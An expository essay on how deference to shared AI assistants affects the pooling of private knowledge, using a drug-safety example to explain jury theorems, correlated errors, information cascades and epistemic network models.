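# Can a Society That Defers to AI Assistants Still Pool Its Private Knowledge?

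## What it takes to pool private knowledge

Information aggregation combines evidence scattered among many people into a common belief or decision. It happens in juries, markets, elections, scientific journals and drug-safety registers. Economists took up the problem after Friedrich Hayek wrote in the 1940s about knowledge that exists only in dispersed fragments, and political theorists, statisticians and computer scientists study their own versions of it. AI assistants add a new channel. Many people now ask the same few systems questions and then write reports, papers and web pages, which developers use to train the next systems. An assistant can spread what one person has learned to millions of others, but its answers can also replace what those people would have noticed and reported themselves.

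### One drug, many doctors

Suppose a new drug sometimes injures the liver, but its trials were too small to show it. A few hundred doctors across a country each see one or two patients with an odd blood test. No single case proves anything, but drugs have been withdrawn on the evidence of scattered cases like these. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal, and that for 71% of the products the best evidence at the time consisted of case reports. The share was 35% among products launched since 2000, though that figure is based on only 26 products.

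A doctor who sees such a patient today may well ask an AI assistant about the case. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Many of them use the same system. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes a study of how 950,000 clinicians used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. The platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries were about clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about matters outside their specialty.

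Suppose the assistant, relying on the trials, answers that the drug does not harm the liver. Each doctor is reassured, keeps the patient on the drug and records the blood test as unrelated to the drug. An AI tool may well draft the record too. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that 30% of physicians use AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

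Developers then train later medical models on these records and articles, and a system can also look up new text without retraining. For instance, the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* mentions an agreement under which OpenEvidence's answers can draw on everything the JAMA Network's medical journals publish. So the next doctor who asks about the drug gets an answer supported by several hundred reassuring notes, none of which contains an independent finding of safety. What that doctor does and writes can then inform later answers in the same way.

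*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in radiology. A small collapsed lung can be barely visible on a scan, so AI-assisted reports repeatedly give "no acute findings", and a model trained on those reports learns the absence of disease as the norm. The team also tested an extreme form of the retraining step. They trained a language model on 216,307 radiology reports, had it generate new ones, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the generated reports alone, and repeated this for four generations. By the end, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sample, and the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. The speed of this decline is not a forecast, because hospital archives still hold a great deal of human writing. When the team mixed real data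 back in and filtered for quality, much of the variety survived.

Most of the circuit has already happened in public, with an invented disease. Early in 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an eyelid condition they had made up. By April of that year, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as a real illness, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Futurism reports that peer-reviewed papers went on to cite the preprints, so the literature now included a condition that no one had observed in a patient. The citing scientists may have found the preprints through a chatbot or through an ordinary careless search.

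Private knowledge was already poorly pooled before AI assistants. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a systematic review of 37 studies that found a median under-reporting rate of 94% for adverse drug reactions. Even after someone reported a reaction, the first withdrawal took a median of six years in data from Onakpoya and colleagues. A fair assessment of AI assistants has to compare them with that record as well as with an ideal.

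### The ideal, and how close a vote comes to it

The formal models share a few terms. The *state* is the unknown fact that people are trying to get right, which here is whether the drug harms the liver. A *private signal* is a piece of evidence about the state that only one person has, such as the odd blood test a doctor saw in one patient. Signals are noisy, and *q* is the chance that a signal points to the true state. The *efficient benchmark* is the belief that would result if all private signals were pooled without loss. *Deference* means acting on an adviser's answer, or repeating it, regardless of one's own signal. *Partial deference* means giving some weight to both the answer and the signal.

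Suppose that q = 0.7 and that harm and safety look equally likely at the start. By Bayes' rule, each signal of harm multiplies the odds of harm by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each signal of safety divides them by the same amount. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that only the difference between the two counts matters in this simple setting. If eleven doctors hold seven signals of harm and four of safety, the difference is three, and the efficient benchmark is a belief of about 93% that the drug is harmful.

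A plain majority vote captures much of the benefit of pooling. One doctor who follows a single signal is right 70% of the time. A majority of three independent doctors is right 78% of the time, a majority of eleven about 92%, and a majority of 51 more than 99%. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the general result in 1785. The modern statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the voters' successes are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. It approaches certainty because, as the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near each voter's chance of being right, which is above one half.

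The theorem matters most where signals are weak, as they usually are for a rare side effect, because a reliable answer then requires many independent people. At q = 0.55, a majority of eleven doctors is right only 63% of the time, hardly better than one doctor alone, but a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time.

### What shared errors do to the numbers

Independence is easy to lose, because people who never meet and who vote in secret can still err together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that common causes are enough to correlate their votes, such as the same witness reports, the same concepts and methods, or even the same heat or noise in the room. An assistant that a whole profession consults is also a common cause. For example, it gives doctors who have no other contact the same evidence and the same way of framing the question.

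The loss can be put in numbers. Let *n* people each make a judgement, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. If one judgement has variance σ², the average of n independent judgements has variance σ²/n. With correlation, the variance of the average is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, asks how many independent judgements would give an equally steady average, and the answer is the *effective number of judgements*:

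n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This equals n when r = 0, and when r = 1 it equals 1 however many people take part. In between, it can never exceed 1/r. With r = 0.1, which looks like a mild correlation, eleven people count as only 5.5 independent people. A thousand count as about ten, and adding another thousand makes almost no difference.

This number matches the spread of the vote share, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Aksu shows that two groups with the same r can have quite different chances of being right. For example, suppose q averages 0.7 and r is 0.1 in each of two large crowds. In the first, shared circumstances shift everyone's accuracy between about 0.85 and 0.55, equally often. Because accuracy never drops below one half, the majority in a large enough crowd is practically always right. In the second, accuracy is about 0.75 on most questions but falls to 0.3 on roughly 12% of them, where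 something misleads everyone at once. The majority is therefore wrong about 12% of the time, and adding voters doesn't reduce that. For a shared adviser, the average correlation is less informative than the chance that the adviser pushes most people to the wrong side together. The formula also treats every pair of people as equally correlated, whereas real professions have clusters with their own teachers, hospitals and software.

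*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) covers the case where the common cause is the evidence itself. In one example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror finds it damning. The paper proves that, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors cancels out mistakes in reading the evidence but doesn't correct flaws in the evidence itself. The same applies to doctors who disregard what they have seen in their own patients and judge from one assistant's answer. If such answers mislead one time in ten, a majority vote among a million doctors would be right at most 90% of the time.

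Because of results like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible but accepts the more modest one that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

### Signals, beliefs and verdicts

The effective number counts only judgements, but people can also contribute evidence. If a thousand doctors repeat one answer, they count as a single judgement, even though each has seen different patients. Whether the evidence from those patients can be recovered depends on what the doctors pass on.

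A doctor can pass on a signal, such as the details of a patient, the dose and a blood test taken three weeks after the first tablet. Others can then combine it with their own cases, check it, or notice that two reports describe the same patient. The doctor can instead pass on a belief, such as "I am 70% sure that the drug is to blame". Others could work out this belief from the signal, but not the reverse. If two doctors are each 70% sure because of different patients, the pooled belief should be about 84%. If both have read the same case report, it should stay at 70%. Someone who hears only the doctors' beliefs can't tell which figure is right.

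An action or a verdict, such as stopping the drug or writing "unrelated", carries even less information. Eleven doctors can return the same majority verdict whether they split six to five or all agree. Yet at q = 0.7, their pooled signals would support a belief of 70% in the first case and about 99.99% in the second.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that it can matter a great deal whether people see each other's private signals or only their choices. Later people become almost certain of the truth if each person sees all the earlier signals, but if they see only a sequence of two-way choices, learning can stop early, in what economists call an information cascade. Finer choices reveal more of what people know. If people can pick any point on a scale from 0 to 1 and do best by matching their belief, each choice reveals the chooser's belief, and an observer who knows what the chooser had already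 seen can infer the signal from it. But if the scale stops at 0.75, everyone whose belief is above that point makes the same choice.

Readers of clinical notes seldom know what the writer had already seen, and an assistant makes that harder to tell. The same phrase, "unrelated to the drug", might record a doctor's careful look at the patient, an assistant's answer, or a mixture of the two. The doctor may well have typed their own observations into the query, but the query goes to the company that runs the assistant, and colleagues read only the note.

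### Four ways to fall short

A society can miss the efficient benchmark in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. First, people may defer to an answer and ignore their own signals, so that what they saw does not affect what they do or write. Second, one adviser, or several that make the same errors, can mislead many people in the same direction. Third, readers or the developers of the next model may count the same evidence more than once, for example by treating fifty notes that repeat one answer as fifty findings. Fourth, people may never gather some of the evidence, as when a doctor who already has an answer does not order a blood test.

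## Why deferring can be right for each person and costly for everyone

People who repeat an assistant's answer need not be lazy or gullible. Deference can be each person's best policy and still have a cost that appears only when many people adopt it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The adviser is right more often than I am.
2. I am therefore right more often if I adopt its answer.
3. If everyone adopts its answer, nobody's own evidence shows in what they say.
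4. The adviser and the public then lose evidence that they would have used.

Suppose the eleven doctors, each with one signal that points the right way 70% of the time, again have to make a judgment, but now with an assistant that is right 90% of the time and whose errors have nothing to do with their patients. A doctor whose signal contradicts the assistant should still side with it, because by Bayes' rule its answer remains 79% likely to be right. But three such doctors who compared notes should overrule it, because three contrary signals together reduce that probability to 41%. If each of them just writes down the assistant's answer, they never learn that they should overrule it.

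Deferring raises each doctor's accuracy from 70% to 90%, and the group is then also right 90% of the time. If the eleven doctors instead pooled their signals with the assistant's answer, weighting each by its reliability, the group would be right about 96% of the time. Deferring therefore leads to more than twice as many errors as pooling.

### Free-riding on other people's judgement

List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, found the same conflict in Condorcet's jury theorem. A voter who understands the theorem and wants to be right has a reason to vote with the majority, because doing so raises the voter's own chance of being right. But the copied vote adds no support to the majority's conclusion. List and Pettit measure a vote's support by the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true. An independent voter who is right with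 probability p adds log(p/(1 − p)), however the others have voted. Anyone who doesn't know that one vote was copied overrates the evidence, because a majority of k out of n is then really k − 1 out of n − 1 independent votes.

Free-riding on a majority limits itself, because a voter who suspects that the others are also copying has no reason to join them. This limit is weaker with a shared assistant, because its accuracy depends on existing trials and case reports. A doctor who knows that every colleague defers to the assistant therefore still has good reason to defer. But later users will be worse off if developers train the next system on the notes these doctors write this year.

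Hazlett's *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief* (2016) defends people who prefer to judge for themselves against the charge of selfishness, arguing that their independence benefits society, although other considerations can outweigh the benefit. A draft on the same theme, *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, illustrates the benefit with a group of hostages whose captor will free them if they solve a hard true-or-false problem in arithmetic. They agree to work separately and compare answers, but one of them, Elinor, copies her neighbour. Her answer is as likely to be right as her neighbour's, but the group has one fewer independent answer to check against the others.

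Hazlett extends the point to elections. Voters draw on nearly all their beliefs when they vote, so taking beliefs from one another makes their votes less independent. However, the draft allows voters to defer to someone who doesn't vote, because the jury theorem requires only that voters be independent of each other. This exception covers an AI assistant, which has no vote, only if the deference also meets a condition the draft adopts from the philosopher David Estlund. The deference must not be blind, which means that voters who take the advice must be right more often than the advice itself. People who adopt every answer fail this test because they are right exactly as often as the assistant, but people who follow it and catch some of its errors pass.

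### What agreement among experts is worth

Dellsén (2020), in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, asks how much outsiders can learn from agreement among experts. Dellsén calls experts autonomous to the extent that other experts' opinions do not directly influence what they accept. Autonomous experts may still learn from one another's evidence and arguments, as long as they assess these themselves.

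Dellsén measures a group's dependence by taking the probability that all its members accept a hypothesis and dividing it by the product of their separate probabilities of accepting it. The higher this ratio, the less autonomous the group. The proof then uses Bayes' theorem:

P(true | all accept) = P(true) × P(all accept | true) / P(all accept)

If the members of two groups are individually just as likely to accept the hypothesis, and both groups are equally likely to agree on it when it is true, the less autonomous group agrees on it more often overall. Its agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because Bayes' theorem divides by the overall probability of agreement.

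This result depends largely on the assumption that both groups are equally likely to agree on a truth. If the less autonomous group agrees more often overall but no more often on truths, all its extra agreement must be on falsehoods. If both groups are instead equally likely to agree on a falsehood, the result reverses. In practice, two doctors who explain their reasoning to each other may both recognise a real harm more often than two who never talk, without raising more false alarms together. Their agreement is then better evidence. Dellsén also derives the original result from a weaker condition, under which the less autonomous group may agree on truths somewhat more often, but this too is an assumption about how the group performs.

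So the value of agreement depends on whether a shared adviser adds more false agreement than true agreement. In the running example, this depends on the number of doctors. When two independent doctors agree that the drug is harmful, the probability of harm is 84%. When two doctors repeat an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the probability is 90%, so deferring makes their agreement more informative. But when three independent doctors agree, the probability is 93%, and it rises with each additional doctor who agrees. When doctors only repeat the assistant, it stays at 90%, even if there are a thousand of them.

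### When everyone hears the same results

A group can also stop gathering evidence too soon when nobody defers to anyone's opinion. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favour the new treatment test it. It is better, but both experiments happen to come out slightly against it, which has a 16% chance in the example. Once everyone has heard both results, even the most hopeful researcher's estimate has fallen to 46%, so nobody tries the treatment again. If that researcher had known only their own result, their estimate would still have been about 56%, and they would have run another experiment.

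Zollman's simulations, which adapt a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeat this choice over many rounds. The old treatment has a known success rate, and researchers learn about the new one only if someone uses it. In each round, they use whichever treatment seems better, then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule using their own results and those of their linked colleagues. Zollman compared a circle, where each researcher sees two neighbours' results, with a wheel, which adds links from one researcher to everyone, and a complete network, where everyone sees everything. Over 10,000 runs for each network, the circle settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among those with six, density, the share of possible links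 that exist, predicted failure better than any other standard measure. In a dense network, a run of unlucky results with the new treatment reaches everyone at once, and if everyone returns to the old treatment, no new evidence can correct the mistake.

The history of stomach ulcers shows how this can happen. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported that biopsies from more than 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. The study was large and careful, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers for over twenty years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed the idea was right and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

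In Zollman's model, less communication helped noticeably only when learning was hard because the options were nearly equal, the researchers few and the batches of data small, so it would be rash to conclude that scientists should talk less. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of settings. Zollman's original treatments had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With six researchers, the circle's advantage over the complete network shrank to about two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and practically disappeared at 53%. The advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The circle always reached it but took 1,977 rounds.

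Rosenstock and colleagues add that a real community can seldom tell beforehand whether it is in that position. In their preprint, they call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", though the published abstract does not repeat the phrase. They suggest gathering more data, or having some people test the option they currently think worse. Their results do support a broader idea from Zollman's 2010 version of the model, that a community does better if disagreement lasts for a while before it settles. Sparse links can prolong disagreement, and so can stubborn researchers. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to teams in general and adds that noisy communication can also help.

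An assistant that passed every new result to every doctor at once would work much like the complete network and would usually speed up learning. The danger would be greatest for rare side effects in small specialties, where differences are slight and cases are few. The remedy would be to keep some doctors checking rather than to hide results from them.

### When the adviser is better only on average

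We can usually grant that the adviser is right more often than the person asking. Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* points out that for nearly any question, someone else is better placed to find the answer. This is often true for clinicians who ask an assistant about matters outside their specialty.

But the assistant's average accuracy can hide questions on which a doctor shouldn't defer. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time on the nine questions in ten that published research covers, and 45% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If a patient's blood test is right 70% of the time, the doctor should defer to the assistant on the first group of questions and trust the test on the second. A side effect that the trials were too small to detect belongs in the second group. Always deferring is therefore best only for doctors who can't tell the two groups apart,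 and an assistant that sounds equally confident about both makes them harder to distinguish.

### Believing the adviser and reporting the patient

A doctor who is right to believe the assistant can still record what the patient showed. The doctor could write that the blood test was abnormal three weeks after the first tablet, that they found no other cause, and that they continued the treatment because the assistant rated the drug an unlikely cause. The doctor has then deferred in both belief and action but still shared the evidence. If all eleven doctors write such notes, a reader can combine their cases and overrule the assistant where the evidence justifies it.

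Dellsén defends a similar separation between what an expert reports and what they believe. A doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what the symptoms and test results alone suggest, while privately believing something else. Dellsén limits the ideal of autonomy to "expert acceptance", meaning what a person treats as true when speaking as an individual expert. Their beliefs may still take account of everything they have heard. Everett's *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* likewise distinguishes believing what is most probable on all the evidence, including what peers and authorities say, from keeping one's own original view.

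Doctors can also reveal their private evidence by reporting how confident they are. A doctor should be about 95% sure of the assistant's answer if the evidence from the patient supports it, and 79% sure if that evidence contradicts it. A reader who knows how reliable the assistant is can therefore infer from the doctor's confidence which evidence the doctor saw.

List and Pettit describe a committee whose members all first reveal their private judgements truthfully, and then each vote with the majority. Their votes are no longer independent, but the unanimous result is right exactly as often as the original majority, because everyone's judgement has already counted. The final vote conceals only the size of that majority.

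Private evidence can survive even when everyone defers, but it disappears when people report only their conclusions, which they often have reason to do. A form may have room only for a verdict, and as List and Pettit observe, people's reputation or pay can depend on their record of correct judgements. A doctor may not want to sign a dissenting opinion that is probably wrong, even if colleagues could use it. Asking for the observation as well avoids this problem, since an abnormal blood test is a fact about the patient whatever caused it. But reporting observations separately can't supply the result of a test that nobody ordered because they already had an answer.

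### What the adviser does not already hold

The pool loses little when a doctor says nothing if the assistant already has that doctor's evidence. If a hospital automatically sends the system every test result, dose and date, for example, a note repeating the blood test would, in List and Pettit's terms, give no further support to any conclusion. Doctors who know only the published trials the assistant relies on would add no new evidence either, though independent readers could still catch mistakes in the assistant's reading of those trials.

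Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) describes the knowledge such a system is likely to lack. It argues against central economic planning. Hayek accepted that a group of chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but pointed to another kind, knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full. He argued that nearly everyone has some advantage of this sort over everyone else. He also thought such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details that matter for the decision.

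In the drug example, this might be a patient's remark that the tiredness began after a change of dose, or a doctor's knowledge that this patient never takes tablets on time. An AI assistant can take in more of this than Hayek's planners could, because it can read free text as well as statistics, and a doctor can type such details into a query. Some knowledge that was local in 1945 can therefore now be collected centrally, and this will be true of more of it if companies connect assistants to patient records. But a detail remains local if no one writes it down, or if it stays in a query that nobody else learns from.

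Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the person on the spot and let prices convey information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even though most of them don't know why it rose. This works because people buy and sell based on what they know, which moves the price. But if doctors follow the assistant's answer regardless of what they see in their patients, their prescriptions don't reveal what they saw.

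## Information cascades, with and without a shared AI adviser

Even without an AI assistant, doctors can end up hiding what they know from one another by taking account of what their colleagues do. Suppose they decide one after another whether to keep prescribing the drug. Each sees every earlier decision but not the blood test behind it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that perfectly rational people in this position soon stop using their own evidence. Two papers from 2026 add a shared AI signal to their model.

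### How a cascade starts

Harm and safety are equally likely at the start. Each doctor has one private signal with q = 0.7 and wants only to be right. The first doctor has no other information and follows the signal. If this doctor keeps prescribing, everyone can infer that the signal indicated safety. The public belief, which is the probability of safety for someone who has seen only the decisions, is then 0.70.

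If the second doctor also has a signal of safety, the doctor keeps prescribing. If the second signal points to harm, the two signals cancel and the doctor is indifferent. We assume for now that indifferent doctors follow their own signals, so the second decision also reveals a signal. After two decisions to keep prescribing, the odds of safety are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a belief of 0.845.

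The third doctor should prescribe regardless of the blood test result. A signal of harm would only lower the belief to 0.70, which still favours safety. The third decision therefore reveals nothing about the test, and the public belief stays at 0.845. All later doctors face the same choice and learn no more from colleagues than the third did. This is an *information cascade*, in which people's best action no longer depends on their own signal, so their actions reveal nothing new.

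A *herd* is a run in which everyone from some point on takes the same action. In this model a cascade always produces a herd, because every doctor's evidence is equally strong. But a herd can also form without a cascade, when each member would have acted differently on a strong enough contrary signal but none received one. Each decision in such a herd still adds a little evidence, unlike decisions in a cascade. Someone who sees only the decisions can't tell this kind of herd from a cascade, so *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (2004) also asked participants for their beliefs.

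### How often the herd is wrong

To find the chance of a wrong cascade, take the doctors in pairs. The first two both have correct signals with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both have misleading ones with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise their decisions differ, the two signals cancel, and the third doctor is in the same position as the first. The process repeats until a pair agrees, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is

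0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155.

A majority vote among five independent doctors would be wrong about 16% of the time. A cascade is hardly more accurate, however many doctors take part, because on average only 3.4 of them reveal their signals before it begins.

The original paper settles ties with a coin instead. A second doctor with a contrary signal then copies the first half the time. Both doctors choose correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and wrongly with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, so the chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195/0.79, or 0.247. That is not much better than the 30% error of one doctor working alone. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give a formula that covers both cases. If indifferent people follow their own signal with probability b, the chance of a wrong cascade is

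(1 − q)(1 − bq) / (1 − 2bq(1 − q)).

In their experiments, about 85% of indifferent participants followed their own signals. At q = 0.7, that rate would make 18.9% of cascades wrong. The choice between tie rules affects whether a shared AI makes things better or worse, as discussed later.

Luck in the order of decisions can outweigh the evidence. The eleven doctors from the earlier example have seven signals of harm and four of safety, which together support a 93% belief in harm. If they decide in a random order and follow their own signals when indifferent, they will herd on safety about 16% of the time because doctors with reassuring tests happened to decide early.

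### Why cascades break easily

A cascade reflects only the few signals that started it, so a million matching decisions are no better evidence than two, and a little contrary evidence can break the cascade. Suppose each doctor's blood test is right with probability q = 0.7. If doctors follow their own test when the evidence is tied, a published report against the cascade that is as reliable as one test is enough to make the next doctor with a contrary test act on that test. If they flip a coin instead, two matching decisions support a belief of only 0.753, because the second doctor may have copied the first, and a contrary report that is right 57% of the time is enough.

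Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public reports help when q = 0.75. Without any, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. With an average of one report per thousand people, each no more informative than a private signal, this rises to 86%, and with an average of ten, to 98%. This is encouraging for drug safety, where a few published case reports could free many doctors to act on what they see.

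The paper also gives examples of fragile behaviour outside the laboratory, though they are harder to interpret. In a New Mexico village with 84 growers, the share planting a high-yielding hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided it tasted worse. The sudden reversal fits the model, but the growers had eaten the corn, so they were learning from results as well as from their neighbours' decisions.

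### When richer choices or stronger signals help

A wider choice of actions can reveal more of what people know, but only if small changes in belief change what they do. In a model that Abhijit Banerjee published independently in 1992, they often don't. As Bikhchandani and colleagues describe it in their 2021 survey, people look for one point on a line and earn a reward only if they choose exactly that point. Some have no signal. Others have a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they can't tell which. A near miss earns nothing, so nobody shifts their choice slightly to reflect weak evidence. They pick the point their own signal suggests or copy someone else's choice, and copying hides what the copier knew. Early choices can therefore fix the whole group on a wrong point, even though there are infinitely many to choose from.

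Stronger signals can also protect a group. In 2000 the economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed that people making a sequence of two-way choices like this one eventually settle on the right action if and only if their private signals are *unbounded*, meaning there is no limit to how strong a signal can be.

An example adapted from the survey illustrates the condition. Suppose the blood test gives a score x between 0 and 1, and high scores are more common when the drug is harmful. In one version, the probability density of a score is 1/2 + x if the drug is harmful and 3/2 − x if it is safe. Even the most extreme score then favours harm by only 3 to 1. If the public belief in safety passes 75%, no test can overturn it, and the group can stay wrong for ever. In the other version, the densities are 2x and 2 − 2x, and their ratio, x/(1 − x), grows without limit as x approaches 1. However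 long a wrong run has lasted, some later doctor will see a score strong enough to break it. Because every doctor knows this, each further decision to keep prescribing is weak evidence that the drug is safe. The doctors eventually herd on the right action without ever being in a cascade.

In medicine, the nearest thing to an unbounded signal might be a patient whose liver tests worsen every time the drug is restarted. Evidence from one such patient could outweigh many colleagues' decisions. But the guarantee concerns the very long run. According to the survey, the expected time until the last wrong decision can be infinite, and no data could distinguish extremely rare, conclusive signals from no such signals.

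The guarantee also requires people to know how good everyone else's signals are. *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity* instead assumes that people are unsure of this and judge each action by its worst case. With enough uncertainty, cascades become practically certain again, however strong the signals are. In the survey's explanation of a model of this kind, someone who considers breaking a run fears that the people in it were very well informed, whereas joining the run risks wasting only their own noisy signal.

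### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with urns. Six people took turns publicly guessing which of two urns was in use, and earned money for a correct guess. Before guessing, each privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, which pointed to the right answer two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses should have produced one. But Goeree and colleagues point out that participants whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

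A sequence of only six people leaves little room to observe what happens after a cascade forms. Goeree and colleagues ran the experiment with 20 or 40 people in each sequence and signals that were right either 5/9 or 2/3 of the time. Only 25 of their 322 sequences ended in an unbroken cascade, whereas the standard model predicts that practically all of them would. In the others, cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, typically several times.

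Later participants could learn from these breaks, because 84% of the people who broke a cascade held a contrary signal. More than 21% of the wrong cascades that broke were followed by a correct one, whereas fewer than 6% of the correct cascades that broke were followed by a wrong one. Cascades lasted much longer when signals were stronger. Unbroken ones appeared in 5 of 172 sequences at q = 5/9, 20 of 150 at q = 2/3, and 28 of 30 at q = 3/4, although the last figure comes from a single session. The doctors' q of 0.7 falls between the last two values, where behaviour seems to change quickly.

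People broke cascades because they relied too much on their own signals. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and compared participants' choices with those that would have earned them the most. To earn the most, participants should have abandoned their own signal whenever it was more likely wrong than right. On average, they did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1.

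Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, confirmed the bias but found it to be smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the signals' reliability from the draws participants happened to receive, whereas the comment used the true reliability, which participants knew. In a set of 30,683 decisions that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's, people went against their own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached about 61%, or odds of 1.6 to 1. When following others was the better choice, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. In those situations, they still earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them.

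So the bias left each person modestly worse off, but it also added evidence to the public record that a perfectly rational person would not have revealed. Suppose the third doctor's test contradicts two earlier decisions. If doctors break ties by following their own tests, the odds that the third doctor's test is misleading are 2.3 to 1, and the average participant would just about follow the earlier decisions. If doctors break ties with a coin flip, the odds are only 1.3 to 1, and the average participant would act on the test and so reveal it.

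### An adviser that everyone sees

The 1992 paper already gives a reason to worry about shared advisers. If the first person in line has a slightly more accurate signal than the rest, the second person defers, and so does everyone else. If the first person's signal is slightly less accurate than the rest, the second person uses their own, which gives later people more to learn from and leaves everyone from the third person on better off. For a similar reason, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that releasing noisy public information before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off.

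In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model social-media users who judge whether a news story is true after seeing an AI's prediction and the judgements of earlier users. Every user sees the same prediction and knows that everyone else sees it too. The model also describes doctors who all consult the same assistant before deciding.

If the AI is at least as accurate as one private signal, the first person follows it regardless of their own signal. The second person therefore learns nothing about that signal from the first person's choice, and follows the AI too. The same holds for everyone after them, so no one's choice reveals their private signal, and the crowd is wrong exactly as often as the AI. If doctors' tests are right 70% of the time and their shared assistant is right 71% of the time, the whole profession would make the wrong decision in 29% of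 cases.

An AI that is less accurate than one signal leaves some room for private evidence, but it makes cascades in its favour easier to start than cascades against it. When the first two signals conflict, the second doctor sides with the AI instead of being indifferent. One doctor who agrees with the AI is enough to start a cascade in its favour, while a cascade against it takes two more decisions against the AI than for it. At q = 0.7, the group ends up agreeing with the AI 88.6% of the time when the AI is right, and rejecting its answer 62% of the time when it is wrong.

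These figures imply that when the AI is right just under 70% of the time, the group settles on the wrong answer in about 19% of cases. Once the AI reaches 70%, everyone defers to it and the error rate rises to 30%. The AI would have to be right nearly 81% of the time to bring the error rate back to 19%. Lu and colleagues also ask when a group does better by deferring to an AI than by treating its answer as one more piece of weak evidence. The break-even accuracy is 84.5%, the same as the confidence in an answer after two matching decisions.

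People decide whether to defer based on how accurate they think the AI is, but the result depends on its actual accuracy. In one simulation, the AI was right 55% of the time. When people overrated it enough to defer, the share of groups that reached the truth fell from about 77% to 55%. When people trusted a good AI too little, they only missed out on the information it could have added.

To see how real people weigh an AI's advice, Lu and colleagues reanalysed 480 sequences from an earlier experiment. In each sequence, eleven participants judged one news story. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants' first impressions only 51.5%, so a calibrated person would have given the AI as much weight as 18 impressions. On average, participants gave the AI about half the weight they gave their own impression, but about 3.5 times the weight they gave another participant's judgement. When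 they saw the AI's answer before forming an impression, they gave it about six times the weight of another participant's judgement.

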